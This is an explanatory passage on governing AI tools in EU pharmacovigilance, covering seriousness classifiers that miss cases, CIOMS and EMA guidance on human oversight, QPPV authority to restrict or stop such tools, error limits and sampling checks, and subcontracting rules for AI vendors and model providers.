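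These percentages measure how much work the method saved, not how many of the dismissed signals were false. A second drug that can cause a reaction did not necessarily cause it in this patient, and sometimes the two drugs cause harm together. If the woman in Porto had also been taking paracetamol, which can damage the liver, the method could have removed her case. It could also have removed every other patient who took both medicines, hiding a dangerous interaction. CIOMS notes that the method still needs validation and that medical experts manually checked its output in the study.

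### When people decide on filtered evidence

AI makes the decision when a classifier puts a case in the slow queue or a program removes a duplicate. An error may be hard to find, but the system usually stores the label, so someone can later compare it with the original report. In other cases, a person makes the final judgement, but software selects what that person reads. The decision is recorded under the person's name, and their reasoning may be sound even if the software left out relevant evidence.

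Lopez and colleagues built a system in which four AI agents prepare each case for an assessment on the Naranjo scale, ten questions whose scores add up to a rating from "doubtful" to "definite". One agent searches PubMed, a database of medical research, and retrieves up to three articles, with abstracts where available. It summarises them for another agent, which writes an assessment. A junior human assessor then reads the agents' reasoning and gives the scores.

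Across 1,562 drug–event pairs, the final ratings agreed with the expert reference 79.4% of the time. The description suggests that the junior assessor who gave the final ratings also drafted the reference. If so, the same person gave the scores in both conditions, and the agreement partly reflects that person's own judgement. Agreement was 85.4% on whether something other than the drug could explain the reaction, but this was only modestly better than chance because most answers were the same.

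Suppose the important article on liver damage was the fourth search result. The assessor would see a well-written summary of three other articles and no sign that one was missing. *Confident but unsupported* (2026), a study of language models and drug-induced liver injury, warns that a model may treat an absence of retrieved evidence as reassurance. The model can then report that "there is no evidence of liver damage" when the search only returned nothing relevant, and an assessor could reasonably accept that report.

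Two other CIOMS examples involve the same problem. In one of them, use case G, staff at an organisation use a language model to search and summarise hundreds of thousands of safety documents. The organisation collected no formal performance figures and relied on users to check the answers. Users can notice an irrelevant document or a bad summary, but they can hardly tell when the tool has failed to return a relevant document.

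In use case D, GPT-4 translated questions in ordinary language into database queries. It succeeded in 8.3% of attempts when it had only the structure of the database and in 78.3% when it also had a document explaining the company's terms. A query that runs but leaves out the follow-up reports is harder to spot than one that fails to run, because it returns a plausible list. A scientist may then base a signal assessment on that list.

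Another reason such errors are harder to notice is that staff normally measure a tool's performance by correcting the output they see. If they never see the material the tool wrongly excluded, they don't correct those errors, and the measured error rate stays low. An inspector who later reads the file will find a human decision that fits the evidence in it.

In *AI in pharmacovigilance*, a presentation for EMA, Pinheiro and Durand (2024) described established signal procedures as highly sensitive, which leaves some tolerance for errors. One missed report will often not matter if ten others point to the same problem. This argument works when errors are random, but it is much weaker when one tool makes the same mistake with every report. They also identified the automatic filtering of cases, just before human review, as an opportunity for AI.

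A classifier or a language model that filters evidence can overlook the same kind of information in every case, without a list that shows what it excludes. People filtered evidence before AI too, when a clerk decided which emails looked urgent and a librarian's search terms determined which articles an assessor read. But different clerks overlook different things, and anyone can read a list of search terms.

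### An invented company with 100,000 reports a year

An invented company receives 100,000 reports a year, of which 20% are serious. Its classifier catches 95% of the serious cases, so it marks 1,000 of them non-serious. Assume that it also gives a false alarm for 10% of the non-serious cases:

| | Marked serious | Marked non-serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually serious | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
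| Actually non-serious | 8,000 | 72,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 27,000 | 73,000 | 100,000 |

The QPPV would see that staff handled 27,000 cases in the fast queue and submitted nearly all the serious ones within 15 days. Staff would complain about the 8,000 false alarms because they have to open each one. A monthly summary might correctly show that the classifier is right 91% of the time and that 98.6% of the cases it marks non-serious are non-serious.

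The 1,000 missed cases would not appear anywhere as a group. If 600 of the reactions occurred outside the EU, the company might submit none of those cases to EudraVigilance. It would submit the other 400 within 90 days, and EMA's monthly report would not show the errors, as in the Porto example. If a case processor corrected an error on day 60, however, the report would show the case as 45 days late. Correcting labels would therefore make a company look worse in the report than never checking them.

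The QPPV could estimate the size of the problem from the validation report, because 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. This is possible only if someone reports the share of serious cases missed, not just overall accuracy. The estimate also assumes that the classifier performs as well on this year's reports as it did in the test. A new medicine, a new country or a different reporting form could change its performance.

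Staff could check the classifier directly by rereading a random sample of the slow queue, but the sample has to be fairly large because only about one in 73 cases there is serious. If they reread 50 cases, there is a 50% chance that they find no errors. If they reread 300, they would expect to find about four, which would still be consistent with a classifier that catches anywhere from 88% to almost 99% of serious cases.

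Even a good estimate of the total would not show which patients' cases the classifier misses. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cases concern one medicine, for which the company receives 400 serious reports a year. Half of that medicine's serious cases would be in the wrong queue, even though the classifier catches 95% of serious cases overall. The QPPV would find this only if someone broke down the errors by product, language or source.

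A classifier that misses 1,000 serious cases a year may still be worth keeping. If the clerks who previously did the sorting missed 8% of serious cases, they would have missed 1,600. The company can also lower the cut-off for flagging a case as serious. If the classifier then caught 99% of serious cases, it would miss 200. If this caused 16,000 more false alarms a year and each took 20 minutes to resolve, staff would need about 5,300 extra hours, or roughly three full-time employees.

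## What oversight of an AI system requires of the qualified person

Someone has to decide whether catching 800 more serious cases is worth 5,300 hours of work. The QPPV is responsible for the pharmacovigilance system this decision concerns, but a project team may have chosen the cut-off months earlier while considering a supplier's quote. A QPPV who had no part in that choice will struggle to answer for it.

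EU law does not list the steps for overseeing an AI system. The fullest account so far is the CIOMS report on AI, published on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* web page. Its recommendations are not binding, but regulators helped write them, so a company should expect inspectors to know them.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS borrows three terms from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop helps design the system and monitors how it runs, while the system makes individual decisions alone. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system, and can override it.

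The translation assistant described earlier has a human in the loop, because a translator checks each text. The regulator's software for finding duplicates has, at best, a human on the loop, because the regulator plans to audit it periodically instead of checking each result. The company in the Porto case could put a human in command by, for example, deciding not to use its classifier for the new tablet during the first two years of sales. The model was trained on few reports about that medicine, and each serious case matters more while doctors still know little about it.

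Definitions of these labels vary, as CIOMS acknowledges. Its executive summary describes a human on the loop as someone who checks a result the machine has produced, which would also fit the translator. Under the Commission's definition, a human in the loop must be able to intervene but need not do so. A case processor who could open any email in the slow queue, but opens none for two months, might still meet that definition. A company that writes "human in the loop" in its master file has therefore told an inspector very little. It should state who looks at which results, how often, and whether before or after the results take effect.

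No QPPV could be in the loop for 100,000 reports a year, so the role fits best with being in command, while other people work in or on the loop and report what they find. Being in command becomes harder as the number of tools grows, a situation CIOMS calls "human on many loops". Suppose a company uses separate models for intake, translation, coding and duplicates, and each handles 97% of cases correctly. Each team can report a good result, but if the errors are independent, only about 89% of cases (0.97⁴) get through all four steps without an error. Someone has to check the whole process, and the QPPV is the person whose legal duty covers it.

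CIOMS says that some human oversight is always necessary. If a company has nobody in or on the loop in any major or supporting process, it should justify this with a documented risk assessment and take measures to reduce the risk. In the Porto example, rereading a monthly sample of the slow queue would put someone on the loop. If nobody rereads anything, the company needs to document why that is acceptable. This would be easy for a tool that sorts emails by language, because the next person notices a mistake at once. It is hard to see how the company could convincingly justify it for a classifier that can keep a serious case from São Paulo out of EudraVigilance altogether.

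### Hearing about the system in time

Under GVP Module I, the company should tell the QPPV about significant changes to the safety database. For AI, CIOMS recommends starting governance earlier, while the company is still collecting requirements or comparing suppliers' products. Later objections are more expensive. If the QPPV asks for more testing after the company has signed a three-year contract and moved its clerks to other work, the company has to pay for the clerks' work as well as the contract while testing continues.

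CIOMS also wants later changes to get the same scrutiny as the original system. With a language model, the change may be a reworded instruction, a new randomness setting or an update by the supplier. An IT department could reasonably treat all of these as routine maintenance, so the company should agree in advance which changes go to the QPPV. That list should include changes to the cut-off score.

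The QPPV also needs to know whether the model keeps learning. The company that tested GPT-4 on case intake used a locked version of the model, so its test results remained valid until someone replaced that version. The translation assistant learns from the translators' corrections at set intervals, and the team recalculates its quality score after each update. Approving such a tool means approving the procedure for updating it, including the result that would make the team reject an update.

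### Challenging the risk assessment

A risk assessment should cover the technology, the way the company uses it, and the likelihood, detectability and impact of errors. CIOMS describes a method from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, that reduces much of this to two ratings. The first is how much the model's output influences a decision compared with other evidence. The second is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The FDA designed the method for evidence that supports regulatory decisions, but it also works for the tools in a case-processing department:

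| Tool | Influence on the decision | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness classifier | High, because the label alone selects the queue | High, because a report may be late or never submitted |
| Suggested MedDRA terms that a coder confirms | Moderate | Moderate to high, because a search may miss the case |
| Sorting emails by language | High | Low, because the next reader notices |

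Canada's government uses a longer questionnaire for automated decisions in its own departments. It has 65 questions on risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 on mitigation, worth up to 75. The result places the system in one of four impact levels. CIOMS suggests the questionnaire as a possible model for companies. A fixed set of questions makes it harder to leave out an awkward one, but a system with one dangerous weakness can still get a good total score if its other answers are harmless, so a QPPV who receives only the total should ask for the individual answers.

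Assessors can also make a mistake by giving a tool a single rating when the company uses its output in several ways. The duplicate-detection software, for example, needs one rating for studies of case series, where reviewers can correct its groups, and another for signal statistics, where nobody corrects them. The type of error matters too. CIOMS treats missed duplicates in a very large database as having little or no effect on patient safety, which may be right but doesn't cover false duplicates.

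A company's reasoning about risk and oversight may also be circular. According to CIOMS, the level of risk should determine how much human oversight a system needs, but an assessor may take existing oversight into account when rating the risk. Suppose a company rates its translation tool as low risk because a translator checks every text. A year later, a manager cites the low rating as a reason to check only one text in ten, but the rating depended on checking every text. Before agreeing, the QPPV should have someone rate the tool again as if only one text in ten were checked.

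### Agreeing on error limits

CIOMS recommends that companies define their performance measures and acceptance criteria before testing a system. Otherwise, a team that has seen the results can choose a threshold the model has already met. The criteria should also reflect that some errors are more serious than others, so a single accuracy figure is not enough.

For the invented company with 100,000 reports a year, the QPPV might agree that the classifier must find at least 95% of serious cases overall and at least 90% for every product and language. The second condition would have caught the medicine for which half the serious cases went into the wrong queue. A third condition might cap false alarms, since staff who face too many start to rush.

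The law still requires companies to report every serious case on time, even if the tool meets these limits. Meeting them means only that the company considers the tool good enough to use alongside other checks.

Setting the limit also requires knowing how well people do the same work. If a system cannot match established human performance, CIOMS recommends a manual step in which a person fully controls the final result. A company that has never measured its clerks' performance could have two experienced people independently sort the same set of old cases, then settle their disagreements with a third person. This would also show how often experts disagree about what counts as serious. It would be unreasonable to require a model to make fewer errors than there are disputed cases in the test.

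Finally, somebody has to turn the limit into a rule for routine use. The invented company puts about 6,100 cases in the slow queue each month. If staff reread a random 500 of them, they should find about seven serious cases as long as the classifier catches 95%. If its performance falls to 90%, they should find about 14. Chance affects both numbers, so the company has to choose the count at which it will act:

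| Company acts if the sample contains | Chance of a false alarm in a month at 95% | Chance of noticing a fall to 90% within a month |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more serious cases | About 25% | About 92% |
| 12 or more serious cases | About 5% | About 70% |

The stricter rule would trigger an unnecessary investigation roughly every four months. The looser one would miss a real deterioration in three months out of ten, though a second month's sample would usually reveal it. A statistician can calculate these odds but cannot say which risk the company should prefer. Someone who answers for the safety system should make that decision, and a QPPV can understand and defend it without knowing how the classifier works inside.

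### Seeing how the system performs

CIOMS recommends a period of intensive observation after deployment, because real cases reveal wrong assumptions that testing did not. People might check a high proportion of the output at first, then gradually less as the results justify it. For the first three months, staff in the Porto example could reread every case in the slow queue within a week of its arrival. They would still have time to report any serious case they found by the 15-day deadline, and the company would learn the classifier's true error rate on its own reports.

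After a change, staff should increase checking again and focus their samples on what changed. If the company introduces a new web form for patients, a random sample of all cases might contain only a handful of those forms, so staff should sample the forms separately until they know the classifier can handle them.

The QPPV does not need every log file. A useful regular report would include

- the estimated share of serious cases missed, and the size of the sample behind the estimate;
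- the results by product, language and source;
- all changes to the model, its instructions or its cut-off since the last report;
- failures and near misses, including errors that a person corrected in time;
- checks that staff had planned but did not carry out.

Rereading cases that the AI system has already sorted is easy to postpone when the workload rises, and fewer errors are then found because nobody is looking for them. A fall in the number of corrections may also mean either that the model has improved or that reviewers have begun to trust it too much.

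A company can also run a second, independent model alongside the first, an option CIOMS calls AI-assisted human oversight. People then need to review only the cases on which the models disagree. This takes much less work than rereading random samples, but it cannot replace them. If both models were trained on the same old cases, in which clerks had overlooked the phrase "on the ward", both may miss it and agree, so the comparison would not flag the case.

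### Restricting or stopping the system

CIOMS says companies should have measures ready to intervene in an AI system or even disable it. Its report discusses a seriousness classifier that misses serious cases, which is almost exactly the failure in the Porto example. The company could have people review all the cases marked non-serious until it has understood and dealt with the problem. It could also retrain the model on recent or difficult examples, or take it out of service if nothing else works at a reasonable cost.

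It is often enough to restrict the classifier instead of switching it off. The QPPV might exclude one product or language, or lower the cut-off while staff investigate. These options work only if the company has built them in. If a single switch controls the tool for 40 products, everyone will be under pressure to leave it on. This is another reason to involve the QPPV before the company buys the software.

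Stopping an AI system and replacing it with full human review takes many hours of staff time. The invented company's slow queue receives about 200 cases a day. When somebody discovers the fault, roughly 3,000 cases in the queue are less than 15 days old, and the company can still report any serious ones to the authorities on time. Rereading them would take 500 hours at ten minutes each, and staff should begin with those closest to the deadline. They should then reread the older cases, where any serious one is already late. Reviewing the new cases that arrive each day would take at least six more full-time employees.

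The QPPV's right to stop the classifier is of little use if the company no longer has people who can sort reports by hand. CIOMS expects AI to reduce the size and experience of the pharmacovigilance workforce, and compares this to the effect of moving work abroad. The QPPV's practical ability to switch off a tool can therefore shrink each year even if the QPPV's job description stays the same. CIOMS also recommends including AI in the business continuity plan, but this helps only if the plan specifies who will do the work. The company could test the plan by sorting all reports by hand for a few days each year and counting how many it finishes.

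The procedure should also state who may give the order. CIOMS proposes that a governance body with members from different departments oversee each system, then hand it over to the process owner once it is in routine use. If a serious risk emerges, the body may have to take over again. A committee can sensibly decide whether to retrain a model, but it is poorly suited to urgent decisions, such as whether to keep using the model over a weekend. Under Module I, the QPPV should have authority to implement changes to the system, so the company could let the QPPV order an immediate restriction and have the committee review it afterwards.

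### Who is accountable in the CIOMS report

According to CIOMS, accountability rests with the organisation that owns and operates the AI system. When the company approves the system for use, a pharmacovigilance expert typically becomes accountable for its results and for adapting the processes around it. The governance body chooses the accountable people for each phase. EU law instead makes one named QPPV responsible for the whole pharmacovigilance system, whoever else the company appoints.

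CIOMS does not explain how its expert relates to the QPPV. Its list of abbreviations includes the marketing authorisation holder and the master file but not the QPPV, and its chapters on risk, human oversight and governance do not mention the post. The governance chapter contains a grid with examples of the people who should take part in each phase:

| Phase | Governance task | Examples of people involved |
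|---|---|---|
| Collecting requirements | Consider how the AI fits into the existing system | Pharmacovigilance and AI experts |
| Development | Agree on performance measures | The same, with data scientists and IT and ethics specialists |
| Approval before use | Refine the measures after testing | Pharmacovigilance and AI experts, data scientists, senior management |
| Early use | Approve measures to reduce risk | Pharmacovigilance and AI experts, IT specialists, data protection officers, cybersecurity experts |
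| Routine use | Make the AI part of the normal quality system | Pharmacovigilance and AI experts |

The grid includes data protection officers, whom EU law also requires in many organisations, so it is a little surprising that it omits the QPPV. The most likely explanation is that CIOMS wrote for a worldwide audience, and "pharmacovigilance expert" is broad enough to include a QPPV. But an EU company that copied the grid into its procedures could follow every line without involving the QPPV.

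The two approaches are compatible if the company keeps the roles separate. The company bears the legal obligations. The expert answers to the company for one tool's results, and the QPPV makes sure that every tool has such an expert, who has the necessary time and information and reports problems. If a company named the QPPV as the accountable expert for all its AI systems to save a post, one person would have more results than they could follow, and nobody would be left to question the expert's judgement.

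Giving the role to the manager whose department's costs the software is supposed to cut would be just as unwise. CIOMS says governance should be independent of the business case, but it also recommends including project managers or sponsors in the governance body so that oversight gets enough money. Both points are reasonable, but the second puts people with an interest in the project's success on the committee that can suspend it. Giving the QPPV a seat on that committee and the right to take disagreements to senior management would provide some balance.

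The examples in the report suggest that organisations often settle these questions late. The regulator's duplicate-detection software had screened more than 30 million reports, but the regulator had not fully assigned the roles for its routine use. CIOMS says that in two experimental projects, one on database queries and one on filtering signals, the developer was accountable during the experiment and a human expert would become accountable if the tool went into regular use. An expert should not accept that accountability without the test results and a list of known weaknesses. If nobody is willing to accept it on those terms, the QPPV has a good reason to oppose the launch.

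### What EMA and the FDA ask of companies

In 2024, EMA published a reflection paper on AI across the life of a medicine. For pharmacovigilance, the paper makes the marketing authorisation holder responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting the performance of its models, and for including them in its pharmacovigilance system. The QPPV's duty covers everything in that system, including these models. EMA is fairly permissive about models that continue to learn while they classify reports, which makes the procedure for approving updates more important.

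The paper also gives two reasons for extra care. In CIOMS's summary, a use has "high patient risk" if it affects patient safety and "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects regulatory decisions. A seriousness classifier may well meet both definitions, because missing a serious case can delay a warning to patients and distort the evidence that authorities see.

EMA and the FDA announced common principles for AI in medicine development on 14 January 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026). The ten principles also cover safety monitoring after a medicine goes on sale. Companies should, for example, define clearly what a model is for, match their checks to the risk, bring in people with the right mix of expertise and manage the model throughout its life. The principles are too general to settle how many serious cases a classifier may miss, or who should decide. They are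 useful mainly because a company with one global safety database can expect EU and US regulators to ask similar questions.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems means designing them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. CIOMS expects companies to need a case-by-case legal assessment to determine which of the Act's risk categories a pharmacovigilance tool falls into.

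EMA is preparing more specific guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance as a set of questions and answers, a format it chose so that it can add answers as experience grows. In May 2026 it launched a survey on what the guidance should cover, according to its notes of a meeting with industry on 2 June. Industry representatives supported the format and asked for answers on validation and performance monitoring, human oversight, transparency and governance, and what inspectors will expect.

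Two weeks later, EMA had early results. The respondents, who included regulators and companies from both human and veterinary medicine, considered human oversight the most critical topic, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting of the group that steers data policy for the EU's medicines authorities. A public consultation on the draft is scheduled for the second quarter of 2027, according to the minutes. At the meeting, the group also approved a new team to keep EMA's AI guidelines consistent, though the scientific committees will still adopt the final texts.

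The legal weight of the answers is uncertain too. Article 31 of the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would have EMA and the Commission develop guidance on AI across the life of a medicine. Regulators told industry that the questions and answers will contribute to that guidance, but the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act in June. A company that introduces a classifier now will probably have used it for a year or more before EMA finishes its answers, and its QPPV will have to justify the error limits and the checks under the existing general rules.

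## Delegating safety tasks to vendors and to software

A company that pays a contractor to process its case reports can depend on a seriousness classifier that the contractor chose. The QPPV still needs to know how many serious cases the classifier misses and must be able to have it restricted, but the people who can provide the figures or change the settings work for another company.

### Can a QPPV delegate to software?

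GVP Module I allows the QPPV to delegate specific tasks, under supervision, to "appropriately qualified and trained individuals", and gives the example of a safety expert who looks after certain products. The QPPV must keep oversight of the system and an overview of every product's safety profile, and should document the delegation. This wording comes from the Romanian medicines agency (NAMMD)'s English edition of the final module, *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013 on approval of the Guideline on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* (2013). EMA's revision history lists no change to Module I between July 2012 and August 2025.

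On a plain reading, software cannot be a delegate because it is not an individual. Training a classifier has little to do with the qualifications and training records the module expects of staff. The module treats IT systems as equipment, alongside office space and storage, and the master file lists computer systems separately from the tasks the QPPV has delegated.

Handing a task to software is still worth thinking of as delegation, because the task needs supervision just as it did when a person performed it. Before the company in the Porto example introduced its classifier, a clerk sorted the emails and a team leader supervised the clerk. If the company treats the classifier as equipment, it will validate the software before launch but may not ask anyone to supervise the sorting.

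When a company uses a classifier to triage cases, it can still make a person responsible for triage, such as the head of case intake, who uses the classifier as one tool among others and has to monitor it. If the company cannot name anyone, nobody has taken over the task, and the QPPV will have to explain to an inspector why a critical process has no owner.

The duty to record and submit reports belongs to the company, so most case processing is not the QPPV's to delegate. The delegation rule matters more when software takes over part of the QPPV's own work. For example, a language model might write a monthly summary of each product's safety profile. The QPPV can use this summary as they would one from an assistant. But a QPPV who reads nothing else has in effect given up the overview that the rule requires them to keep, and would probably not notice if the model left out a new cluster of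 liver cases.

### What the company keeps when it subcontracts

Delegation by the QPPV differs from subcontracting, in which the company pays another organisation to carry out part of its pharmacovigilance. Article 6 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows a company to subcontract "certain activities" but leaves it fully responsible for the completeness and accuracy of the master file. Under Article 11, the company also remains responsible for making sure that an effective quality system covers the subcontracted tasks. Module I says more broadly that the company always keeps ultimate responsibility for all pharmacovigilance tasks.

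Under GVP Module VI, the chapter on case reports, the reporting period starts when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, receives the minimum information for a valid report. If a doctor's email containing this information sits in a contractor's queue for two months, the company is late, even if none of its own employees knew about the email.

Under Module I, the company should inform the QPPV early about any partnership that affects the pharmacovigilance system and involve them in preparing the contract. It should also make sure that the QPPV can get information from its contractors.

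### What changed in February 2026

The European Commission's 2025 amendments turned much of this advice into law. Since 12 February 2026, every subcontract has had to include

- a clear description of the third party's roles and responsibilities;
- its obligation to exchange safety data with the company and, if relevant, the method for doing so;
- arrangements for audits and inspections;
- its agreement to accept audits by or on behalf of the company and inspections by the authorities.

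*European Commission Updates Rules on Pharmacovigilance Activities for Human Medicines* (Van Bael & Bellis, 2025) points out that a contractor's agreement with its own subcontractor must cover the same four points. The contractor also needs the company's written consent before it subcontracts any pharmacovigilance task.

The amendments changed audits as well:

| Matter | Until February 2026 | Since then |
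|---|---|---|
| Auditing a subcontractor | Module I recommended regular audits or other methods of control | The company must audit, taking into account the risk of the activity |
| Scope of the company's audits | The quality system, at regular intervals | Together, the audits must cover all pharmacovigilance activities in a defined period |
| A contract without an audit clause | The company depended on the subcontractor's goodwill | The duty to audit applies anyway |
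| Passing work to another firm | Depended on the contract | Requires the company's written consent |

Article 13 requires the audit even if the audit clause has "not yet" been included in the subcontract. The preamble states that audits and inspections should go ahead whether or not the contract mentions them. This counts against an argument a subcontractor could make, that "yet" limits the rule to old contracts the parties are still renegotiating. EMA and the national authorities take the same view as the preamble in their updated inspections guideline, as RAPS reported.

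A company needs a contract clause that gives its auditors access to a vendor, because a rule requiring an audit does not itself oblige the vendor to let them in. The clause should preferably include a right to end the contract if the vendor obstructs an audit. If a vendor in Texas refuses to admit an auditor and its contract does not cover audits, the company may have to go to court or find another vendor, and it will be in breach of its own duty in the meantime. EU inspectors cannot force entry to an office in Texas either.

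The amendments also leave some terms undefined. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that they do not specify what "regular" audits are. *Adapting to Change Key Compliance Risks Under the Revised EU Pharmacovigilance Rules*, from the law firm Sidley, describes uncertainty about which third parties count as subcontractors, whether the company has to audit all of them directly, and how far it can delegate the auditing. EMA's *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026) covers only the monitoring of EudraVigilance. The GVP module on audits is the natural place for an answer, and Bahri scheduled its revision for the third quarter of 2026, with a public consultation. Until regulators provide an answer, each company has to decide for itself whether its AI supplier is a subcontractor.

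### A chain of four companies

Suppose the company in the Porto example pays a contractor in Hyderabad to process its cases. The contractor rents safety software from a vendor, and the software uses a language model that a fourth company runs. When the doctor's email arrives in the contractor's mailbox, the software sends the text to the model with an instruction the vendor wrote. The model returns the patient's details and the label "non-serious", so the software puts the case in the slow queue, and the contractor's staff open it two months later.

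The contractor is clearly a subcontractor, because it collects, codes and submits cases for the company. The vendor's status is harder to determine.

A vendor would argue that it only supplies equipment. The master file has a separate entry for computer systems, which suggests that the Commission did not regard every supplier of such systems as a subcontractor. If supplying something essential were enough to make a supplier a subcontractor, the company would also have to audit its email provider and the owner of the data centre. The contractor chose the software, and its staff are supposed to check the results.

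However, Article 13 covers any third party that the company has subcontracted to carry out pharmacovigilance tasks "in whole or in part", on its behalf or in conjunction with it. Module I lists the collection and timely submission of case reports, coding, and the detection of duplicates among the critical pharmacovigilance processes. If the contractor had hired a second firm whose clerks sorted the emails, that firm would clearly be performing part of the task. It would be odd if the sorting escaped the audit rules because the firm used a model instead of clerks.

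Each argument is right about some vendors. The law supplies no test for telling them apart, but a sensible one is who controls the judgement while the system is running. A vendor that delivers a program and leaves the contractor to test it, set the cut-off and approve updates is supplying a tool, whereas one that runs the program on its own servers, writes the model's instructions and changes them when it sees fit is making decisions about the company's cases. Many contracts fall in between. For example, the contractor may formally approve the cut-off but have no data with which to question the vendor's default, in which case an inspector could reasonably conclude that the vendor set the cut-off.

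By the same test, the provider of a general language model is usually a supplier. It processes millions of texts for customers in every industry and does not know that a particular text concerns a medicine. The vendor set the model's task. One can still argue that the model performs the task "in part", since its output alone sent the case to the slow queue. That argument is much stronger if the provider adapts a model to adverse reaction reports for the vendor, or if the provider's staff review the results.

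| Company in the chain | What it does | Likely status | What the marketing authorisation holder can audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-processing contractor | Receives, sorts, codes and submits cases | Subcontractor | All the work it does for the company |
| Vendor that only licenses a program | Delivers and repairs the program | Supplier | Whatever the contract allows, and the contractor's own tests |
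| Vendor that runs the program and controls its settings | Determines how the software sorts cases | Probably a subcontractor | Its part of the work, even without an audit clause |
| Provider of a general language model | Processes text on the vendor's instructions | Probably a supplier | Whatever the contracts allow, often only documents |

A company that is unsure whether a vendor is a subcontractor or a supplier is usually safer treating it as a subcontractor. If this proves unnecessary, the company has wasted some time on negotiations and an audit. If it wrongly treats the vendor as a supplier, an inspector may find that the contract lacks the mandatory terms, that nobody gave written consent or carried out an audit, and that the master file's list of subcontracts is incomplete.

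Applying the same caution to the model provider can leave the company with a declared subcontractor that it must audit but cannot, because a large provider may refuse to sign the mandatory terms for a company three contracts away. The company does better to record why it regards the provider as a supplier, and to show an inspector how it controls the risk by other means.

Data protection law gives the company another way to get information. The doctor's email contains health data, so the contractor, the vendor and the model provider will generally be processors under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A processor needs written authorisation to engage another processor and must allow audits of how it handles personal data. These rules apply even if the model provider performs no pharmacovigilance task. They let an auditor check where the email went and who could read it, but not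 how often the model misses a hospital admission.

### Hearing about changes further down the chain

The contractor in Hyderabad may want to replace its old keyword rules with the language model. If the vendor is a subcontractor, the contractor must get the company's written consent. If the vendor only supplies a tool, the amendments do not require consent, and the company may not learn about the model until an audit a year later. A contract can prevent this by requiring the company's approval before anyone uses AI on its cases, whether or not the vendor is a subcontractor.

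Consent also covers only the choice of firm, so it isn't needed when the model provider replaces one version of its model with another. Suppose the provider gives the vendor 60 days' notice before withdrawing the current version. The vendor takes 30 days to adapt its instructions before it tells the contractor, and the contractor takes another 20 days to tell the company. The QPPV then has 10 days to test the new version on old cases, decide whether it misses more of the serious ones, and arrange for people to do the work if it does.

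If a proper test takes six weeks, the company should agree on at least six weeks' notice of a new version and have the vendor notify it directly. It should also make sure that the contractor can go back to manual sorting if the company rejects the new version, because the old one may stop working on a fixed date.

Audits need similar planning, because different firms hold different evidence. At the contractor, an auditor can compare a sample of emails with their labels, check whether staff reread the slow queue, and ask who approved the cut-off. At the vendor, the auditor can review the history of changes to the instructions, the test results for each version, and the errors that other customers reported. A visit to the model provider would reveal much less. Its engineers could show how they manage versions and protect data, but they have probably never tested the model on this company's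 case reports.

Vendors often offer security certificates instead of an audit. These can be good evidence that outsiders cannot get into the system, but they do not normally cover whether the system recognises serious reactions. If the company tested the system itself on several hundred old cases, it would get better evidence of this than from a certificate or a visit to the model provider.

Sidley expects some service providers to resist direct audits. A vendor with 80 drug companies as customers could reasonably object to 80 audits a year. Since the law accepts audits "on behalf of" the company, several customers could appoint one auditor and share the report, if it covers the functions each of them uses. For example, a company that uses the software for Portuguese emails would learn little from an audit that examined only English ones.

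### Qualified persons who work for a contractor

A company can also subcontract the role of QPPV, which Module I expressly allows. Small companies with one or two products often have little alternative. PharmaLex, a service provider, offers clients a QPPV based in one of its EU or EEA offices and a deputy, according to its sales page *Qualified Person for Pharmacovigilance (QPPV)*. The QPPV must still be a human being, and each pharmacovigilance system can have only one.

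One person may be the QPPV for several companies if they can fulfil their obligations to each, and Module I sets no maximum number. A QPPV with 220 working days a year and five clients has an average of 44 days for each. If every client uses three AI tools and each tool produces a monthly report, the QPPV has 15 reports to read each month, in addition to the safety profiles of the clients' medicines.

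The workload may be manageable in an ordinary month, but it becomes difficult if all five clients use the same contractor and its classifier misses serious cases. The QPPV then has to decide within days whether to restrict the classifier for each client, find out which cases are late and answer questions from several authorities. A company that hires a shared QPPV should therefore ask how many other systems the person covers, which of them use the same software, and who will step in if they all fail at once.

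One advantage of sharing a QPPV is that if they discover at one client that the classifier misses "they kept her in overnight", they will know to look for the same error at the other four. Confidentiality clauses may prevent the QPPV from telling those clients how the error was discovered, so the contracts should allow the QPPV to share information about software faults without naming the client or the patients.

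A more serious problem arises when the QPPV's employer also sells the AI tool. Suppose a service provider supplies the QPPV, processes the cases with its own classifier and charges a fixed €30 per case. Every case that a person rereads reduces the provider's profit. If the QPPV lowers the cut-off or stops the classifier, the provider pays for the extra staff and may lose a reference customer for its product.

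EU medicines law does not prohibit this arrangement. It bars auditors from auditing work they are directly involved in or responsible for, but it has no similar rule requiring the QPPV to be independent of suppliers. However, the company can hardly show that the QPPV has the authority the law requires if the QPPV needs a sales director's permission to restrict the tool.

The arrangement can also have real benefits, since a QPPV who works for the developer can talk to its engineers and may hear about faults before any customer does. The company can keep these benefits and still reduce the conflict. It could

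- have someone outside the service provider test the tool and choose the acceptance criteria;
- give the QPPV the contractual right to restrict the tool for its cases without the employer's approval;
- let the QPPV report directly to its senior management;
- require its own agreement before the service provider replaces the QPPV;
- keep the contracts for the QPPV and the software separate, so that it can end one without losing the other.

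The company also needs someone of its own who understands the subject. The service provider is a subcontractor, so the company has to audit it, including how it supports the QPPV. The QPPV can normally trigger an audit, but a QPPV employed by the service provider would be requesting an audit of their own employer. If the company has no one else who can read a validation report, the service provider will in practice supervise itself.

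### Who pays when the software fails

The EU's Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even without proof of fault. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software.

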